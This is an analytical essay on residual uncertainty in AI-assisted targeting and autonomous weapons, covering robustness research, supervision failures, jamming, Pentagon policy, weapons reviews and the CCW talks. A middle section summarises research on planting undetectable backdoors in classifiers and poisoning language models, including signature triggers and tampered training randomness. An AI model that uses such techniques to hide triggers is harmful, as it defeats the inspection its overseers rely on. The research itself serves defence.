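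The premises show only that nobody can rule such failures out. A model could handle every untested input correctly without anyone being able to prove it. Researchers who look hard for faults in image models nearly always find some, which is strong evidence that such failures exist but not proof.

The argument also does not show that unforeseeable failures are common. If a system gives 1,000 recommendations an hour around the clock and makes an unforeseeable error in one of every ten million, it will make one such error about every 14 months. Kwik's conclusion would still be true of that system, but most commanders would be very satisfied with its reliability.

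"Cannot" is also ambiguous. If a tank and a decoy would produce exactly the same photograph, telling them apart from that photograph is impossible in principle. Nobody can currently read the weights of a large model. Photographing every vehicle in every kind of weather is possible but too expensive. Better technology can overcome a present inability or a high cost, but not an impossibility in principle, so the strength of each premise depends on which kind of obstacle it describes.

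### Settings with fewer surprises

Kwik acknowledges in a footnote that some environments, such as underwater ones, are less complex or cluttered. The open sea is similar, since a radar far from shore detects mostly ships, aircraft, birds and waves. Missile defence can be simpler still, because a radar track consists of a few numbers, such as speed, height and heading, and physics limits how they can combine. For example, no airliner flies at twice the speed of sound ten metres above the sea. Engineers can state the range of each number in advance. They have proved that certain errors never occur within set ranges for small networks with this kind of input, such as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The claim that nobody can list the inputs is therefore much weaker in these settings.

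Even rare errors can add up in such a setting. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile because its flight path met criteria broad enough to cover many missiles of that type. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in a region with about 60 Patriot units. This gave the batteries possibly millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in at least a million observations would be an error rate of at most two in a million.

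Patriot used hand-written criteria, so the case also shows that an older weapon can surprise its users even in a setting simple enough to describe with a few numbers. A learned model would add its own uncertainty.

A setting also stays simple only if other people don't complicate it. An enemy can launch missiles from among fishing boats or along an airliner's route. The USS Vincennes shot down an airliner over the Persian Gulf, where civilian flights were common. Armies benefit least from this exception because they mostly fight on land, often where people live.

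### Could anyone read a model well enough?

Anyone with a copy of a model can find out what it does with a particular image by running it. The difficulty is the number of images. A grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take

$$256^{10{,}000}\approx 10^{24{,}082}$$

different forms, and no computer will ever run them all. Nearly all of them look like static, but nobody has a list of the ones that don't.

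Interpretability researchers try to replace this list with general statements, such as "the model does not recognise tanks without sand", and formal verification is used to try to prove such statements. Both approaches already work on parts of the problem, and no theorem rules out a model that engineers can fully understand. The inspection premise therefore mostly describes what engineers cannot do at present, and Kwik too readily treats opacity as a fixed property of the technology. However, a perfectly readable model could still fail. Its owners would know in advance how it responds to a certain cloth from a certain angle only if their tools flagged the case or somebody thought to check it.

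Inspection can fail more fundamentally when the person who trained the model is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical contractor who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the contractor can slightly alter any input to make the classifier give whatever answer the contractor wants.

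One version of the attack uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce but a program can check. Roughly speaking, the contractor adds a component that changes the model's answer when faint details of the input contain a valid signature. Testers who can run the model but cannot look inside it have no feasible way to find even one input on which its answer differs from that of the same model without the component.

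Another version remains undetected even after a full inspection of the weights and training data. The contractor uses the agreed data and training program, and tampers only with the random numbers the program draws.

These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, as online banking security does. The version that holds under full inspection covers only two simple kinds of network, one with a single hidden layer, and does not extend to the deep networks that recognise tanks. The proofs also assume a malicious trainer, so they do not apply to an accidental fault like the one in Kwik's drone.

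An army may be able to disable a backdoor that it cannot detect. It could supply the random numbers for training itself and demand proof that the contractor ran the training as agreed, although this is much harder if the contractor also designs the training. It could also add random noise to each input, but this works only if the army knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. Goldwasser and colleagues also conclude that if someone invented a training method that made perfectly robust classifiers, and an undetectable backdoor existed for that method, no feasible test could distinguish its classifiers from ones that an attacker could fool on every input. An army would then have to know who trained the model and how, because examining the model would not be enough.

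*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison the training labels is in a weaker position. Poisoned labels that are enough to teach a model when to misbehave are also enough to teach a defender's copy the same rule. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule.

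Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When Kaneko made the rule too hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an army that has never seen it doesn't have, so the result is more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing the first one.

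### Would better models withstand an enemy?

Some researchers have argued that accuracy and resistance to attack conflict, in which case better models could be easier to fool. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) proves this for a set of artificial data. In these data, one cue is right 95% of the time and an attacker cannot reverse it. Many faint cues are right more than 99% of the time when combined, but an attacker can reverse them all. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, then

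$$\text{accuracy under attack}\leq 19\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% accuracy under ordinary conditions can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 99.9% ordinary accuracy can be at most 1.9% accurate. A classifier that used only the cue that withstands attack would be 95% accurate with or without an attack.

Real photographs may not have this structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in four public image collections, the distance between pictures with different labels was three to seven times the size of a typical attack. In one collection of small photographs, even the closest such pair differed by 0.21 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a typical attack changes each pixel by no more than 0.031.

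This distance allows a short proof that accuracy and robustness are compatible. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. If an attacker changes a tank image by less than $r$, the changed image is still less than $r$ from the original and more than $r$ from every image of another class, so its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off. For small changes to images like these, a robust classifier is possible, but we cannot yet build one. The proof does not show how to train one, and it does not cover a printed patch, which can change some pixels completely. Images of vehicles under netting may also be less distinct from one another than those in a curated public dataset.

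Accuracy can even help against an attacker who can try only a limited number of inputs. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) shows that, for a broad class of learning methods, a model with an error rate of about $2^{-k}$ resists an attacker whose number of tries is roughly proportional to $k$. But cutting the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million only doubles the number of tries the model is guaranteed to withstand, and an enemy who has captured a drone can make far more tries than that.

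Larger models and more data have helped only modestly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 image models on disturbances such as random noise, masked areas, altered objects and changes of style. Ten times as much data reduced the disturbances' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. If the 13.4% is a relative reduction and the trend continues, halving the success rate would take a model about 66,000 times as large. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data, so choosing images well may be more efficient than collecting more of them. Few of the disturbances were designed by an attacker who had studied the model, so the results are better evidence about brittleness than about resistance to a determined enemy.

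*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested models against stronger attacks, which made faint changes to tiny photographs. Models classified close to 100% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but the best model got only 74% right under attack. The trend pointed to slow improvement up to a ceiling of about 90%. In a small trial, people also seemed to level off near 90%, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the test itself, which makes a perfect score impossible.

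Getting close to that ceiling would take a great deal of data and computing power. According to *ARMOR*, datasets for detecting objects from the air often hold only hundreds to tens of thousands of images, although each image is much larger than those tiny photographs.

Larger models are not always more robust. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well three versions of one model, with 22 million, 86 million and 304 million weights, spotted defects in objects. The smallest held up best under attack, possibly because the deeper versions amplified small changes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites mixed evidence for language models. Larger ones are generally harder for red teams to break, but attacks that fill the prompt with misleading examples often work better on larger models that accept longer prompts.

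The strongest image models may also be too big for some weapons. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a model with 7 billion weights that scored best in its comparison on distorted photographs. At two bytes per weight, it needs 14 gigabytes of memory. If it splits an image into about 1,000 patches and does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each patch, it needs about 14 trillion operations per image, or 140 trillion a second to process ten images a second. Nvidia advertises its Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, at up to 275 trillion operations a second and 60 watts, though programs rarely reach the advertised speed. A vehicle or a large drone could plausibly carry a model of this size, but a cheap attack drone could not at present. The model with 22 million weights, however, needs only about a three-hundredth of the memory.

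Model size is less of a problem for software like Maven, which runs on servers. Engineers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, but they would have to test whether the small model is as robust. These limits are mostly a matter of cost and will loosen as chips improve.

### Could a system recognise the unfamiliar?

If a model could always tell when conditions had changed, it could stop and ask for help. Some writers cite "no free lunch" theorems as proof that learning cannot cope with the unfamiliar. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the idea with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible answers for the pair, and any prediction is completely right under one of them,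 half right under two and completely wrong under one. If all four are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time on average.

Treating every answer as equally likely means assuming that the six tasted bowls carry no information about the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this assumption is unjustified and in effect presupposes that learning is impossible. The theorems do establish that no method can learn every possible pattern from data alone, so each method must favour some patterns over others.

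Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that real data usually follow simple patterns, which neural networks tend to favour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data. At most one in 512 random strings of ones and zeros can be shortened by ten digits or more, but the labels in real image collections can be shortened considerably. They also distinguish the no free lunch theorems from failures on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, so the theorems give little support to Kwik's argument. A detector trained only on desert images can still work in snow if it favours shape over colour, although an enemy can try to make it fail by changing a tank's outline.

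Other theorems deal directly with detecting unfamiliar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends work first published in 2022, shows that a method trained only on familiar inputs cannot be guaranteed to approach the best possible performance as its data grow, unless there are restrictions on the unfamiliar inputs it may encounter. For example, if a familiar and an unfamiliar vehicle can produce the same image, the best response depends on how often each does so, and how common the unfamiliar vehicle will be cannot be learned from the training data.

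Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar images never coincide. For a standard type of network, Fang and colleagues prove that it is learnable in that case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but even a small grey one has $10^{24{,}082}$ possible versions. The proof guarantees success only as the data grow without limit, so an army might never collect enough. They also show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different situations need different detectors.

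*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is more optimistic. It uses a weaker standard, under which the number of training examples needed may vary from case to case, with no limit fixed in advance. Detection is then possible if every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones. The method accepts an input as familiar only if it is within $\tau$ of a training example. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

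The number of examples needed can be enormous. If ten features describe an image and each has ten distinguishable levels, there are ten billion combinations to cover, although real images would probably occupy only a small fraction of them. An army would also have to know $\tau$, which means knowing how different the enemy's next vehicle will look from every example the army has collected. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the absence of overlap alone is not enough, even under their weaker standard.

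The theorems therefore rule out a detector that works for every possible surprise, but not one that works well on large, obvious changes. If a model were trained on desert images, a detector could plausibly flag an image of a harbour as different from the training data. Kwik's drone is a harder case, because the software may have represented the people it misidentified in almost the same way as people it classified correctly.

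### Compared with people and older weapons

Residual uncertainty is not a good reason to reject a system if the alternative is worse. Soldiers misidentify targets too, but records of their errors rarely allow a fair comparison. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American battle deaths, or 24%. That figure is not an error rate, which would require knowing how many times soldiers decided whether to fire and how many of those decisions were right. It is also high partly because the Iraqis killed few Americans.

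Human analysts clearly beat Maven at identifying objects in tests. This published evidence contradicts a member of the Maven team who, Kraus reports, told Manson that a machine can't be worse than a human. The team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, also said that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot." That could be right, but nobody can test it without the sensor data from the day.

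In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten Afghan civilians. Another team member blamed Google's withdrawal from Maven, arguing that the resulting delay had kept AI off the drones' video feeds. Maven was not used in the strike. The Air Force's inspector general later found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the strike, though not obvious to someone watching live. An algorithm that detects people might have drawn attention to the child. But the crew had also misjudged the intentions of the driver, an aid worker whom they had followed for hours, and correctly labelling the objects in the video would not have shown what he intended.

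### Uncertainty that AI reduces

A system whose own behaviour is uncertain can still reduce uncertainty about the battlefield. Early in Maven's history, more than half of its detections were wrong. Yet during a live American raid in that period, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

A detector can be valuable for directing soldiers' attention but unacceptable for choosing targets. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone is hiding behind a given bush, and 40% of the detector's alarms are right. An alarm then raises the chance to 40%, which is well worth a second look. But if soldiers fired at every alarm, six shots in ten would be mistakes.

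The benefit also depends on whether people and software miss different things. Suppose screeners miss 20% of hidden people and an algorithm misses 50%. Together they will miss 10% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if the algorithm finds only people the screeners would have found anyway. The example of the person in the bushes shows that Maven sometimes found people whom screeners missed, but not how often.

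Better technology may lower the error rate per strike without reducing the total number of errors. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. For example, if better software cuts the share of mistaken strikes from 10% to 5%, and an army responds by making 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of mistaken strikes rises from 10 to 15.

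Better technology will help less with questions about the future. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, so operators can in principle check the answer and retrain the model if it was wrong. Pfaff expects machines to eventually handle most questions about where the enemy is and what it can do.

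What an enemy commander intends is a mystery. Nobody can check a prediction of it in advance, and people may still disagree about the prediction afterwards. If a model predicts an attack on a bridge, the defenders reinforce the bridge and no attack comes, the model may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have changed the enemy's mind. A plan that fails may also have been the best one available. Pfaff therefore wants armies to judge how well staff and software together adapt to a changing situation, not only how often the model is right. More data might improve the prediction, but it could not remove the uncertainty if the commander had not yet decided whether to attack.

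## What can supervision, limits on use and the law do about the rest?

Residual uncertainty is what remains unknown about a system's behaviour after all feasible design, testing and review. An army that accepts some residual uncertainty can still try to prevent the harm it could cause, most obviously by having a person approve each target the software proposes.

### How many errors a supervisor catches

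Suppose 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and a supervisor approves all the right ones. If the supervisor also rejects 80% of the wrong ones, about 2% of the approved targets are wrong. If the supervisor rejects only 20% of the wrong ones, about 8% are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 10% with no supervisor. The benefit of supervision therefore depends on how many errors people catch, and experiments suggest that they can miss a lot.

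In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. One group had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Students in this group knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

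Colin Holbrook and colleagues published experiments in 2024 that more closely resembled targeting. Participants saw a series of photographs flash past, each with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian and whether to launch a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Because they were unsure of their own memory, deferring to a competent robot would have been sensible, but they had seen no evidence that this robot was competent.

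Training may help, though a small amount may not be enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

A more accurate system can also make its supervisor less alert. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Checking recommendations is a different task, but an officer who has seen 500 correct ones in a row could easily check the next one less closely.

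Kraus quotes Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, which describes an officer approving the software's detections "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" The detections may have been easy and correct, but someone working at that speed is unlikely to notice a subtle error.

The number of recommendations partly determines how long a person can spend on each. An official claimed a rate of 1,000 an hour for Maven. At that rate, an army would need about 84 people working at once to spend five minutes checking each recommendation, or six people to spend 20 seconds. In a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said they often spent 20 seconds on a target proposed by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts must verify targets independently. Kwik cites Lavender as an alleged case in which pressure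 to keep attacking displaced checks on earlier strikes.

An army could measure how many errors its officers catch by planting known errors in exercises, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans. It could also have officers judge an image before they see the software's answer. That alone may not be enough, because Holbrook's participants had also decided before the robot spoke.

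A supervisor helps most when they have information that the system lacks. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, he authorised fire because radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an enemy in the same place. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions but that people should still make them. His example also shows that human approval has limits, because a supervisor who sees the same misleading evidence as the machine will probably make the same mistake.

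### When jamming removes the supervisor

The operator of a typical attack drone watches its video and steers it over a radio link. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies until the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal, or the operator can no longer see the video. The drone then does what its designers chose in advance, which might be to land, fly home, circle until the link returns or carry on alone.

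A drone that loses its link to its operator can reliably complete its attack only if it can continue without supervision. If jamming cuts the link on 60% of missions, a drone that always flies home when this happens will attack on at most 40% of them. Armies that face heavy jamming therefore have the most to gain from autonomy and are the least able to rely on supervision.

An operator can keep some control by choosing a particular vehicle before the radio link fails and letting the drone follow it. A person has then selected the target, but nobody can call off the attack if children climb out of the vehicle. An operator can also control the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

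The drones in the two reports from the summer of 2026 may have gone further. If the Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy is right that 10 drones found and attacked targets after losing their link, jamming turned supervised weapons into autonomous ones. His account is plausible because small computers on a drone can now run recognition models. But he develops such drones and benefits if people believe they work, so confirming his account would require independent evidence, such as video with flight records.

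The other report, about the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, is based on wreckage that apparently included no antenna for contacting an operator. This is better evidence, though it comes from one side in the war. It supports the claim that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but it doesn't establish that the drone chose its own target. Someone could have programmed a location before launch, and the drone could have used its cameras only to navigate. The software on its chip might settle the question. Jamming can't have cut a link the drone never had, but the designers may have left out the link because of the risk of jamming.

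News reports are also cautious about autonomous attacks. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few instances but not in large numbers, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from November 2026. A News notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

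### Limits on area, time and targets

If nobody can supervise a weapon during an attack, commanders can still restrict what it will encounter. Suppose a group of drones searches an area of $A$ square kilometres for $T$ hours. Civilian vehicles appear at a rate of $\lambda$ per square kilometre per hour, and the drones mistake each for a tank with probability $p$. The expected number of mistaken attacks is

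$$\lambda\,A\,T\,p$$

The table assumes that $p$ is 0.1% and that the drones hit 90% of the tanks they encounter.

| Search | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected mistaken attacks | Expected tanks hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for 10 hours | 2,000 | 2 | 45 |
| 10 km² for 1 hour, similar ground | 20 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 10 km² for 1 hour, where tanks gather and few civilians remain | 2 | 0.002 | 4.5 |

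Making the search smaller cuts both mistakes and successful attacks by a factor of 100, so the drones still make about four mistakes for every 100 tanks they hit. The ratio improves only in the last row, where the commander has chosen a place with many tanks and few civilians. Limits on area and time therefore work best when an army has good intelligence, but an army that already knows where the tanks are has less need for a weapon that searches for them.

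A time limit also makes that intelligence less likely to go out of date. Suppose scouts report that a road is empty, and civilian cars arrive at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that no car has arrived is 88% after 15 minutes and 14% after four hours.

Limits on use can also make tests more informative. If eight conditions each have four levels, there are 65,536 possible combinations. Allowing commanders to use a system only at one time of day, in one kind of weather and on one kind of ground reduces that number to 1,024. The army then has to keep to those limits even when the weapon would be most useful outside them, for example at night.

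Designers must also make sure that a limit works when the weapon is out of contact with its operators. A drone that relies on satellite navigation to stay inside a boundary may leave it if an enemy fakes the signal. A simple timer is harder to interfere with. If hundreds of copies of a weapon share a fault, a cap on the number of attacks can stop them from all acting on it in one day.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants to restrict targets, and made its case in August 2026 to experts from the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends that autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use.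 A tank rarely stops being military, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time a weapon strikes it.

This restriction would rule out autonomous attacks on the armed pickup trucks that many insurgents use. An army fighting insurgents would lose much of the benefit of such weapons, while one fighting a tank division would lose little. The restriction would also not stop a model from mistaking a tractor for a tank. A hand-written rule can catch some of these errors. For instance, rejecting any "tank" less than five metres long would prevent an attack on a person whose clothing had triggered the label.

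The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that a machine would have trouble recognising wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects, and that police forces or criminals might acquire such weapons. The strongest military objection is that infantry do much of the fighting, so the ban would exclude a large share of lawful targets. Ramos would instead base the limits on where the weapons are used. He thinks they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground.

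### What the Pentagon's directive requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 combines several of these ideas. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approves each attack. They might exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to activate a weapon. The weapon must finish its attacks within a period and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

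Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

According to the passage that Kwik quotes, a modified version of an approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those already approved. Moving the weapon from desert to snow would require a new review if the difference is large enough, as would an enemy learning to deceive it. People could disagree about whether a model that engineers retrain every few weeks has changed substantially.

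The directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. These provisions come from the 2023 version, and the update due by September 2026 may have changed them. The original 2012 version also required certain uncrewed weapons to be designed so that, when communications failed, they would attack only targets an operator had already selected. A drone like the ones Kokhanovskyy described would break that rule if it were one of those weapons.

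### Reviews, precautions and accidents

International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers therefore need to know how the weapon behaves, and if it uses a learned model, they depend on tests that cannot cover every situation.

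The obligation also varies between states. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Kwik reports growing agreement that all states have at least a basic duty to ensure that their weapons can be used lawfully. Kwik also reports that few states carry out reviews. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises people counts as a weapon or "means of warfare". If it does not, an army may be free to field software that recommends targets without a review.

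Kwik's main criticism concerns when states review weapons. Some review a weapon only once, before adoption. Others review it at several stages of development, and some review it again after a modification. In his hypothetical case, patterned clothing causes a drone to make false identifications. None of these practices would necessarily prompt a new review after the resulting deaths, because only the army's knowledge had changed, not the drone or the region. Belgium's procedure comes closer to what he wants, because it requires another evaluation when relevant new information becomes available.

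Article 57 of the protocol sets out a second set of duties, which apply to each attack. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. They must not launch the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive or that the target is not military.

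A commander using an autonomous weapon has to do much of this before activating it, without knowing exactly what it will strike. The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to fulfil, because nobody can recall a drone that has lost its link. A short time limit partly substitutes for cancellation by ending the attack before conditions can change much.

These duties concern what a commander can reasonably foresee. A delegate at the 2026 talks in Geneva called the standard "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Lawyers often trace the idea to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his troops to lay waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge, judging his decision by the situation as it appeared to him at the time.

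Kwik calls a failure a genuine accident if it happens despite all feasible precautions, or if nobody could have foreseen it despite due diligence. The first deaths in his drone case would qualify, because careful tests had missed the fault and no commander knew about it. If a commander had known of several similar incidents and launched the same drones over the same villages anyway, the next deaths would be much harder to call an accident.

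It is less clear how specific the foreseen risk has to be. Commanders know that every learned model has some undiscovered faults. Almost no failure would count as an accident if this knowledge made each one foreseeable, whereas nearly every first failure would if a commander had to foresee the exact cloth and angle. A sensible middle position is that an army should take general precautions against unknown faults, such as limits on area and time, and deal with any particular fault it knows about.

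### Learning from each failure

Kwik's proposal, Iterative Assessment, is meant to prevent repeat accidents after a first one. He presents it as best practice, not as something the law already requires. Under it, forces report what their systems do, analyse the reports, adapt how they use the systems and repeat the legal review. Each approval is provisional, and reviewers look for new data instead of waiting for a complaint.

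Pooling reports from several units may reveal a pattern that no single unit could see. Suppose each of ten platoons normally has 0.2 misidentifications a month. A platoon that has one probably won't suspect a fault, because 18% of platoons have at least one in an ordinary month. Suppose the fault in the drones then causes eight incidents over 30 days at a steady pace. By day 15, a headquarters that collects every report will have four incidents when it expected one. Chance would produce four or more only about 2% of the time. If the headquarters grounds the drones that day, it prevents the other four incidents.

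The analysis does not have to find the exact cause at first. The platoons could not easily discover the cloth and the angle, but they could see that the victims all came from the local population. Kwik thinks that a reasonable commander should act on the broadest plausible explanation until more is known. He describes four responses:

- One commander stops using the drone.
- Another sends more reconnaissance first and uses the drone only if no local civilians are in the area.
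- A third uses it only for defence in places without civilians.
- A fourth uses it whenever nobody in sight is wearing distinctive clothing.

Kwik considers the first three reasonable but not the fourth, because nobody has yet confirmed that clothing is the cause. The rule is useful, but it leaves out what an army would use instead of the drone. If the substitute is artillery that would kill more civilians, grounding the drone could make things worse. Kwik allows for military necessity in a footnote, but the decision should include a comparison of the drone with its substitute.

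After these quick changes, reviewers could formally prohibit the drones in regions where such clothing is common. Kwik expects this to take longer than the one-month operation, so the commanders' own measures have to protect people in the meantime.

He is stricter about his other hypothetical system, the targeting adviser that becomes less accurate when officers write urgently. Having officers avoid certain words might not be enough, because a model that reacts to urgency might also react to anger or desperation, so he would withdraw it until engineers have tested this. The same concern could apply to the drone, since a model with one hidden fault may well have others. But an army can keep a drone away from a region, while officers at war can't reliably keep emotion out of their writing.

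The scheme's first step is a weak point, because a force can report that an AI system has harmed civilians only if it knows that the dead were civilians and that the system contributed. Kwik acknowledges the difficulty of knowing whether the dead were civilians. He cites work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who found that American assessments after strikes often had too few resources and incomplete data. These assessments mostly established whether the strike had achieved its military aim.

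The second problem is worse for advisory software than for autonomous weapons. If a drone selects a target by itself, its part in the attack is obvious. A target that a language model helped to propose may also have passed through a database, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, and any of them could have introduced the error. Suppose an advisory program contributes to 20 mistaken strikes. If the army learns of half of them and traces the software's part in 30% of those, the people who could spot the pattern learn of the software's part in only three. In Kwik's example, a campaign group discovered the civilian deaths. Such a group can visit the site and count victims, but it usually can't find out what software the officers used.

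The strike on the girls' school in Minab shows why the tracing is difficult. It is not established that AI had any role in the strike, and the Pentagon's preliminary investigation pointed to an outdated record. Even if investigators found that a model had passed on that record, they would still have to decide whether that was an AI failure, since the model might have reproduced its source correctly. Either way, the most urgent repair would be to correct the database. But an army would also want to know whether the software had made people less likely to check the record.

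Automatic logs would help. Kwik suggests recording each system's inputs and outputs, as aircraft recorders do. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, data from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the aircraft had been climbing, although crew members had reported it descending. A server can easily keep such a log for an advisory system, but a cheap exploding drone destroys its own records, and jamming may prevent it from sending them back first.

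The proposal could also give armies a reason not to monitor for risks. Kwik writes that nobody can objectively judge a failure to respond to a risk as unreasonable until monitoring has made that risk foreseeable. Taken alone, this would favour a force that never counts civilian deaths. He avoids the problem by assuming good faith and by arguing that commanders must take active steps to reduce uncertainty. For forces that don't act in good faith, an externally imposed duty to investigate and keep records would be more effective than a voluntary framework.

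Even a conscientious army would learn of some faults only after people had died. It can reduce the number of such faults by first fielding a new system in a few units, over small areas and under close observation. But this gives an enemy longer to study the system, and a rare fault may not appear until the army is using the system on a large scale.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a non-binding text after three years of work.

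The text begins by describing the weapons it covers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described these lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Hours before the final text was adopted, the group's chair explained that a system's capabilities mattered, not the use its designers intended. On that reading, in a United Nations transcript, the text covers a drone that is normally piloted but can choose its own targets after jamming. It does not seem to cover a drone that only pursues a particular formation its operators have picked. Nor does it cover advisory software such as Maven, which does not engage targets.

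Predictability was one of the last disputes. According to the ICRC's working paper, the draft of July 2026 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also set requirements for the predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability of how the weapons operate. Some delegates objected that these terms have separate technical meanings. One suggested that a system needs to be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable" to inform human judgment, according to another United Nations transcript.

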